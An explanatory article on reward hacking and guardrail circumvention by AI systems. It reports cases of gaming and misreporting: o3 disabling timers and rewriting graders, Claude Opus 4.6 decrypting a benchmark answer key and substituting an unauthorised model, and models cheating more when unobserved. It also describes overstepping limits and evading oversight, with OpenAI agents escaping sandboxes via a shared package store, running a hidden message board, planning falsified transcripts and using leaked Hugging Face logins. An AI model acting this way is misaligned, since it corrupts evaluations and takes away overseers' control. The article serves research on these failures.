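# Reward hacking and the circumvention of guardrails that slow a task

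## What are reward hacking and guardrail circumvention?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well in an unintended way on the measure its designers reward. Guardrail circumvention occurs when a system reaches a result by going around a limit on how it may do the task, such as a written rule or a blocked internet connection. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A well-known early example of reward hacking is a game-playing program from 2016. By 2026 both behaviours had appeared in language models working with real tools. In July of that year, models from the developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test material, apparently to cheat on tests (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

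### Rewards and proxies

Many of the systems concerned were trained by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score, called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. After the robot acts, a program returns a positive number if the mug has moved closer to the sink and a negative number if the mug is broken. The training procedure then adjusts the robot so that high-scoring actions become more frequent, and the cycle repeats many times. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, selected only for the total reward it collects.

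The owner of the house wants everything in its proper place, but that is hard to write as a formula, so a designer might reward something simpler, such as a low amount of visible clutter. The robot then gets the same reward whether it tidies up or pushes things under the table and into the wrong cupboards. Visible clutter is a proxy, which is a quantity that people can measure and that usually, though not always, tracks what they want. Proxies are common in machine learning. Rogero mentions user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as one for working code.

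OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of reward hacking, a program that the company trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI explained that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

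*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this mathematically. Let *S*(π) be the average score that a policy π collects, and *T*(π) the average amount it collects of what people really want, the "true reward". The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can ever raise *S* while lowering *T*, and unhackable otherwise. In the boat race, circling has the higher *S* and finishing has the higher *T*, so the points are a hackable proxy for racing well. Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackability is a very demanding condition. Across all possible policies, including those that choose their actions partly at random, a proxy that ranks policies at all differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training because it is the same whatever the system does.

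The theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the policy training actually produces could still be good, bad or disastrous. OpenAI itself wrote that proxies often work well.

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" in different ways. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying homework to get the right answers without learning the material. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for behaviour during training and "specification gaming" for similar behaviour once people are using the model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post by METR, a group that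 tests the abilities of AI models, follows the looser and more common practice of calling any cheating on a task reward hacking. METR cautions that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so cheating there is evidence of a habit the model picked up in training.

### Agents, graders and chains of thought

The boat program could only steer a boat, but the more recent cases mostly involve agents. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, to complete a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a fuller definition, which includes making plans, adapting to uncertain outcomes and working "with little to no human oversight". An agent runs in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request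 and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and so on until it stops.

A model often writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts or answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), working in smaller steps can improve accuracy and also indicate how the model reached its answer, which is why investigators want to read the chain of thought.

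A grader is the program or model that scores a system's work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code-based graders, which are fast and cheap but rigid, from language models used as graders, which handle open-ended work but can give the same answer different scores. People can also grade, but they are slow and expensive. For programming tasks, the usual grader is a set of automated tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs, a solution succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. When a developer uses such a grader in training, its score becomes the reward.

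Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world when the agent has finished. An agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader may check either or both, and anything it does not check has no effect on the score.

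### Four kinds of guardrail

Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. "Guardrail" is a broader term for any limit on how a system may do a task, including the many limits meant to save resources or keep work orderly. Guardrails often make the task slower.

Some guardrails are written rules that work only if people follow them, like a sign forbidding running at a swimming pool. In software, one such rule is the code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze, despite repeated instructions to make no changes.

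Technical barriers do not depend on anyone's willingness to comply. A cash machine, for example, pays out nothing without the right code. For AI systems, the typical barrier is a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that restricts internet access or the files a system can alter. An agent can break a written rule by ignoring it, but getting past a working barrier usually takes an action directed at the barrier, which leaves a trace in the transcript. If the barrier is misconfigured, an agent can pass through it without any special effort.

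A task can limit an agent's time or budget. In a made-up test from Anthropic's guide, a customer-service agent must settle a refund in at most ten turns of conversation and pay out no more than 100. The agent must also verify the customer's identity first. A required check like this is a written rule if the agent is only told to do it, and a technical barrier if the payment system blocks payment until the check is complete.

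The last kind is a limit of scope that nobody wrote down but anyone would infer. For example, a plumber who comes to fix a tap should not read the letters on the kitchen table, even if no contract forbids it. Dharna and colleagues describe something similar, an "unarticulated constraint", which they distinguish from a flawed reward. Limits of scope are the hardest to apply after the fact. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 122 test runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. It counted 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that fell outside the exercise's intended scope, including sending malicious files to real people. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access and had misconfigured some of the prompts. Few people would argue that the exercise permitted sending malicious files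 to strangers, but with milder actions it can be unclear whether the agent overstepped or the instructions were poor.

"Circumvention" describes what a system did, whatever the reason. On one METR task, the instructions allowed only a small set of programming operations, but models frequently used forbidden ones and often got a very high score by doing so. METR could not tell whether the models had learned this as a strategy or had just lost track of the instruction. Neither "circumvention" nor "reward hacking" implies deception (causing a false belief) or scheming (hiding one's aims to pursue goals that outlast the task).

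### One coding task, three behaviours

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix the code that calculates sales tax for an online shop. The grader runs twenty tests, each pairing a purchase with the correct tax, and the score is the number of tests that pass. The company also tells the agent not to change the test files or access the live customer database.

The agent might game the measure without breaking a rule, as the boat in the lagoon did. It reads the twenty tests, which the rules permit, and writes code that recognises those twenty purchases and returns the stored answers. Every test passes, but the next customer gets a wrong bill, which defeats the purpose of the task. Even if anyone would infer a ban on this trick, the agent has not breached a limit of scope, because those limits concern what an agent may touch and whom it may involve, and this agent edited only the code that the company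 asked it to edit.

The agent might instead break a rule to do the real task. Suppose the fault depends on how the shop stores customers' addresses, and the agent is supposed to request an anonymised sample and wait a day for it. Instead, it opens the live database, finds the pattern and writes code that calculates the tax correctly for everybody. The code deserves the full score, but a grader that checks only the tests can't detect the breach, which is visible only in the transcript.

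A model might also break a rule to game the measure, by rewriting the test files so that they pass no matter what the code returns. METR has observed models modifying tests and scoring code like this. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related danger called reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the stored form of its objective, for example by altering the reward signal on the computer where it runs.

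Storing the answers is reward hacking, opening the database is circumvention, and rewriting the tests is both. People often confuse the two and so choose the wrong fix. Fresh tests that the agent cannot read or alter would expose the stored answers and the rewritten test files, but the agent that opened the database would still pass them all. A password on the database would keep the agent out but would do nothing about the stored answers.

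Developers and researchers already make roughly this distinction. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers reward hacking in coding and "overly agentic" behaviour under separate headings. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measures how often agents under pressure to hit a performance target put that target ahead of ethical, legal or safety constraints. The rate ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% across twelve models. This definition of a violation depends on how the agent treats the constraint, so it can include an agent that meets its target honestly as well as one that fakes the result.

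Classifying behaviour still requires judgement about what the designers intended, and sometimes an unintended route is the better one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37, with which the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players in 2016, on the same spectrum as undesirable gaming, and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart. METR counted runs as reward hacking when models wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, but says it is unclear whether trying to read absent answers is cheating.

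### What counts as a documented case

Some stories about misbehaving AI are third-hand. A case counts as documented here if there is a record of what the system did, such as a transcript or a log, and either the people who held that record or an independent investigator published an account of it. METR's post meets this standard because METR ran the tests and published full transcripts online. *AI Finds A Way* is useful for older anecdotes because 16 of its 26 accounts are new and come directly from the scientists involved. Companies hold most of the records of recent incidents. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, beyond the reports that accompany each release. Companies have reason to present their own incidents favourably, so outside investigations, such as the one into the Hugging Face break-in, add a good deal.

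The Agent Incident Registry applies a slightly looser rule. Kumar and colleagues admitted a record only if they could retrieve a source and quote a passage establishing the event. They preferred first-hand sources but accepted a secondary report, at medium confidence, when the original was unavailable. They admitted 487 records, 30 of them at medium confidence, and excluded 52 other leads because they could not retrieve a source. They also distinguish harm that a real party suffered from a demonstration that harm was possible. In 92 of the records, an AI system failed without an attacker provoking it, and 87 of those failures had real consequences.

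The figure of 87 out of 92 is not a failure rate, because failures that hurt someone are the most likely to become public and, as Kumar and colleagues stress, nobody has counted all the agent runs from which these records came. A documented case can show that a system did a particular thing under particular conditions, but measuring how often systems do it requires controlled tests that also count the uneventful runs.

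## What have optimised systems done when a test was timed, scored or blocked?

The oldest documented cases come from programs that had no language or beliefs, so bad intentions can't explain them. Most come from digital evolution, in which a computer copies small programs with random changes (mutations) and makes more copies of the more successful versions, over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results from the researchers who ran the experiments.

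### Programs without language

One of these researchers, Charles Ofria, studied digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants, so the process optimised replication rate. Organisms could also raise their rate by performing certain tasks, because the system then ran their code faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and to isolate that effect he had to stop replication rates from improving. Every time a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

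Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave every organism the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system let them through, and back in the main population they replicated faster than their ancestors. No organism had to know about the test for this to happen, because the system deleted every fast mutant except those that happened to stop under the test inputs.

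Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms performed the tasks that sped up replication only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and it could replicate faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

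Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and favours candidate programs that pass more tests. In one project, researchers capped the processor time a candidate could use, to stop programs from running indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and because a sleeping program does no computation, they never reached the cap. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect mark. The researchers noticed that many perfect solutions had appeared at once, looked at the programs, and found them still plainly broken.

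The best-known case of a program stopping the clock involves playfun, which played Tetris and worked by search instead of evolution. Its author first recorded himself briefly playing a Nintendo game. The software then looked through the console's memory for numbers that tended to go up as he played, and treated a rise in them as progress. To play by itself, playfun tried many sequences of button presses on a simulated console and kept the ones that raised the numbers most.

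In Tetris, the player packs falling pieces into complete rows, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Playfun packed the pieces badly and completed no rows, perhaps because merely placing a piece earns a few points. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. It was optimising the numbers in memory, which a lost game would have stopped or reset. Pausing is a legal move, so it avoided the end of the game without breaking a rule. In Bubble Bobble, playfun paused for about a thousand frames while its character was in danger, until the random search found a good continuation, and then it resumed and killed three monsters. Its author thought that a paused game probably still counted as modest progress, since a few numbers, such as the position in the music, kept going up.

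Lehman and colleagues chose surprising accounts from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how often such things happen. But they say the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. In most of these cases the repair was simple once somebody had looked at what the program was doing. The only sign of trouble in the score itself was that it was suspiciously good.

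### Stopwatches and graders

Unlike playfun, language models can often state what the person who set a task wanted. In its June 2025 post, METR reported that it asked OpenAI's o3, after the model had produced one plan to cheat, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did match what the user wanted.

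In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grader timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer it had already computed. o3's program searched the grader's running code for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. As a result, the program seemed to take almost no time. On another task, o3 changed what "equal" meant so that the grader's comparison of answers always succeeded. On a third, it was supposed to build a system that solves programming contest problems, but it replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported a perfect score, then submitted a trivial program.

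METR found that an early version of o3 cheated far more often on some tests than on others, so a cheating rate for o3 means little without the name of the test. The model cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, at roughly 30 percent of runs, and on one RE-Bench task the model eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring function there, but the tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

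METR's detection methods also affect its counts. On RE-Bench, staff picked out abnormally high scores and read the transcripts. If they found cheating in a family of tasks, they read every run in that family, and found many more failed attempts that had not raised the score. HCAST scores cannot go above 1, so cheating does not show up as an abnormally high score. There, METR had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for human review. When METR tried both methods on the same set of runs from an older Claude model, both found two cases, the model reviewer alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. METR concluded that its counts may be significant underestimates.

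METR also gives these tests to people and pays them more for better scores, but it knows of only one person who cheated the way the models do. People do have easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR sees that on rare occasions.

A small experiment from later in 2025 tested the effect of a time limit more directly. Researchers asked four models to write a Python function that sorts lists of up to 10,000 numbers. Automated tests checked both the result and the running time. The researchers tightened the time limit in steps to a tenth of a millisecond, which no Python program could meet without cheating. The models could edit every file, including the tests. Each model attempted 24 versions of the task, once each, and half of the versions were impossible.

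None of the models cheated while the target was reachable. In the 12 impossible versions, GPT-5 mini cheated every time, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated 10 times each, and Llama 4 Maverick cheated twice. Some agents edited the time limit. In one run, Gemini replaced the tests' clock with one that reported a thousandth of the real time. GPT-5 mini never edited the limit, but it sometimes returned an object that delayed the sorting until something read the result. The researchers caught the cheating with automatic checks for known tricks and confirmed the results by hand, which was practical only because the task was so simple.

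The experiment had only one run per version, so chance could account for some of the differences between models. Some prompts also threatened the agent with shutdown if it failed. When the researchers toned down the language, Opus 4's count fell from 10 to 1, while Gemini's stayed at 10. Not every edit was clearly cheating. Some agents wrote that the limit looked like a mistake and that they were correcting it, and a second model monitoring for cheating often accepted such edits as bug fixes when it saw only the code. But half of the versions explicitly forbade changing the time limit, and all four models cheated in at least one of those.

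*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Bowen Baker and colleagues, had already reported in March 2025 that OpenAI models cheated during training, whereas METR and these researchers studied finished models. Rogero reprints some of the chains of thought. The models were supposed to write code that passed tests. One considered making a checking function useless so that it would "always return true". Another kept running out of time, worked out that the tests supplied only an empty input, and decided to skip the work in that case and report success immediately. Its reasoning ends "Let's hack." These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the models cheated, and the models are now old. The examples matter historically because the chains of thought plainly showed cheating that the code alone might not have revealed.

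METR later confirmed this for the finished o3. It gave OpenAI an automatic cheating classifier, which OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past requests to the model. METR then read the 15 chains of thought that the classifier had marked as most suspicious and found that they contained reasoning about cheating, in terse but readable language.

### An encrypted answer key

By 2026 agents could search the web for long periods and might find a test's own answers there. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online. Encryption should stop an agent from reading the test's answer key by accident, although Rogero notes that some answers have leaked onto the web and into academic papers. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes got past the encryption.

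The technology news site The Decoder describes one of these runs. The model started with ordinary searches, then began to suspect that the question came from a test. It went through a list of known tests, ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions, and then started more agents to search for BrowseComp. It found the encryption method and the password in public source code. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, wrote a program to decrypt it, and obtained all 1,266 answers.

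According to Rogero, Anthropic counted two successful attempts to recover the answers and sixteen failed ones. Together these make up at most about 1.4 percent of the model's attempts, if it attempted each of the 1,266 questions at least once. Anthropic later improved its detection method and found three more unintended solutions in its best result for a single agent. Marking them wrong lowered the score only from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. It also found eleven in a version of the test with several agents working together. When it removed the leaked answers and ran those questions again, the agents still got eight of the eleven right, so in most of these cases the shortcut replaced work that they were able to do.

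The encryption was a weak barrier because the password was public. The case matters mainly for how many separate obstacles the model got past, including a file format its tools could not handle. Rogero reports a similar case from the Qwen Team, a group of Chinese AI developers. When the team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get the same result with other commands.

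In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. As Rogero reports, the reviewing model judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This figure can't be compared directly with the BrowseComp rate, because it comes from a newer model, counts only successes, and includes any retrieval of an existing solution, whether or not access to it was blocked. It also depends on the reviewing model's judgement, but it suggests that a high score on such a test may be a poor measure of how well a model writes code.

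### METR's look inside four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. Most outside testers see a model only around the time of its release. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could publish, and then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to veto.

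METR mainly asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Cheating on tests is evidence about motive, since it shows what agents will do to complete a task or to look as if they have.

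METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. Some of these tasks would take a person weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of the test. According to Rogero, it tried various elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric from the testing software.

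The 80 percent figure includes failed attempts and applies to one model on one very hard test. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) notes that the companies' own reports give much lower rates, and attributes the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. It also quotes METR's more general finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One agent was supposed to rebuild a program from scratch but tried to have its new version secretly run the original. Another was supposed to make a program faster but instead disabled the test's timer, much as o3 had done a year earlier.

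80,000 Hours also describes a case in which Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account whose password it was given. The account had no credit left. Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that the task called for GPT-3.5, but that the scorer checked only the final outputs. It then searched online for a free AI model that someone was offering and used that instead. To follow the instructions, it would have had to stop and report that the account was empty.

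METR discloses that any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, and that companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared. It also says that it avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. These terms are a reason to suspect that the public report understates some problems, but they give little reason to doubt the MirrorCode figure, which was included even though it is unflattering to one of the participants.

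### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing measurement

A month later, cheating prevented METR from measuring a model's ability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks shortly before the model's release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set has more than 100 tasks, which take a person from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time.

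For this test, METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies to do better. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task that allowed intermediate submissions, Sol hid code in them that revealed tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

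METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. The reasoning is that the model has not shown it can do the task, although it might have managed it honestly. With few such runs the choice hardly matters, but with Sol it changed the answer enormously:

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
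| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Excluding the runs in which Sol attempted to cheat left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, because Sol had done so in every run of those tasks. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

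METR adds that the wording of its prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on Sol alone. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post because METR had received confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found the results somewhat reassuring. Sol's cheating was fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected and shared other internal incidents, which suggests that its monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if a later model cheated much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

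### Lower rates at the end of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found this behaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model AISI had tested for cheating attempted it, and that cheating turned up in all of its capability tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, puts the number of models at five and says that the tasks were in cybersecurity. That figure counts models that cheated at least once, so it doesn't show how often they cheated, and a model that cheated in one run out of a hundred would be included.

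Cheating rates for newer models come from a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

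Gray Swan uses "reward hacking" to cover both crossing a boundary and fooling a scorer, and the published rates combine the two. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Deleting the file did free up the space, so this was closer to circumvention than to gaming a measure.

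The low figures for the leading models are encouraging, but a test from the previous month had more mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 through an unfinished set of environments that offer the model a tempting shortcut. It cheated in about 10 percent of runs, almost all in two environments, while Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 percent. Gray Swan had found no difference between these two models, so at least one of the tests, and probably both, must be measuring something more specific than a general tendency to cheat.

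peralice also tried adding one line to the start of the prompt in an environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57 percent without it and 53 percent with it. If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it has reason to think that somebody is measuring its behaviour, a low score on an obvious test of cheating may not carry over to ordinary work. The result comes from a couple of days' research in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

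As a check, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task, which was to make a piece of software run faster. The task's grader had a known weakness, and peralice raised the target score so that the model could not reach it easily. Fable 5.2 tailored its program to the particular examples in the test and moved an unusual amount of the work outside the part that the grader measured.

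## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In most of the tests described so far, cheating did little more than make a score invalid. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' activity from April to July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced jointly with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, focuses on what the agents did and wrote from 7 to 13 July.

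### The test and the sandbox

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a piece of software and must use it to break in. As proof, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. According to METR, the agents were clearly instructed to use only the specified flaw and were told that any other approach would fail. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt.

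OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and gave some agents budgets large enough to run for days. Its main protection was isolation. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, a commercial program for storing software packages, inside its own network and let the agents fetch packages from it. All the sandboxes used the same copy of Artifactory, which does not hide one user's activity from another.

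About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had prevented METR from measuring its time horizon. OpenAI says it trained the research model, which was similar in scale to Sol, to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Many of the tasks, by accident, could not be solved in the intended way. A flaw in a program does not always give an attacker a way in, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether it does. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. That is lower than the developers' estimate, so if the estimate is right, models have produced correct flags for some tasks that have no intended solution, presumably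 by other routes. Either way, OpenAI was giving a very persistent model many tasks that it probably could not complete within the rules.

### May and June: notes in a shared store

The agents began using Artifactory in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to files on Google Drive and the agent could not reach the internet. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After looking for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file in the shared store.

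Four days later another agent was missing a file of protein data. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents began to find notes like this and add their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. The agents could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

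By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

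The agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory broke down late on 4 July. While restoring it, OpenAI's staff found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken over the program. They took Artifactory offline, and on 6 July they started a clean copy, which erased the old messages. They also removed the shared login, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

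Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the events of May and June as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time how significant the message board was. They treated the outage as a security problem and fixed the specific flaw. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the board and get online through Artifactory, and fixing the flaw did not address what the model might have learned from that.

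### The imaginary grader

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some were back on the internet within hours of midnight on 8 July, through a different flaw in Artifactory. Later that day, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because its target program discarded the output of the faulty part, which meant the flaw could never reveal the flag. The agent had noticed that others were using the same store, and it posted a request for ideas.

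The message board that grew from this request was much busier than the earlier ones. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found the others, it wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within an hour, one of them suggested that ExploitGym generated its flags with a formula and that agents could work out the flags themselves. Another agent later extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched the formula. The agents could now produce the correct answer to any task, including impossible ones. METR understands that they could have submitted these answers and received full marks.

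They did not do so, because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that, as a second check, a model would read each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents' mistake was reasonable, since their instructions also said that other approaches would fail. But because of it, almost all of their later work was an attempt to get past this second check.

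Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen the calculated flag for their task. They expected the grader to search the transcript for the flag's first appearance and disqualify them even if they later staged a convincing break-in. Some warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and became the main organiser. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], with part of the name redacted. It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The work consisted of three projects: replacing the target programs with versions that agents could break into in the permitted way, falsifying transcripts, and interfering with the grading itself. These projects made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of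 the attack.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so organisers looked for volunteers with little budget left. METR describes one agent that promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another agent pressured it, arguing that the reluctant agent was poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent eventually decided to go ahead, but METR could not confirm that it did.

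This coordination was less effective than it may sound. The agents had conventions for claiming work and vetoing each other's plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky step. They also made confident predictions about their environment that turned out to be wrong. METR saw them reach some results that a single agent probably could not have reached, but says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted them. By 13 July they had still not found a general way past the grader.

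### From 11 to 13 July

On 9 July the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The founder asked whether anybody had login details. The next morning an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Some agents then requested access to private datasets in the ordinary way, and a few of the requests succeeded.

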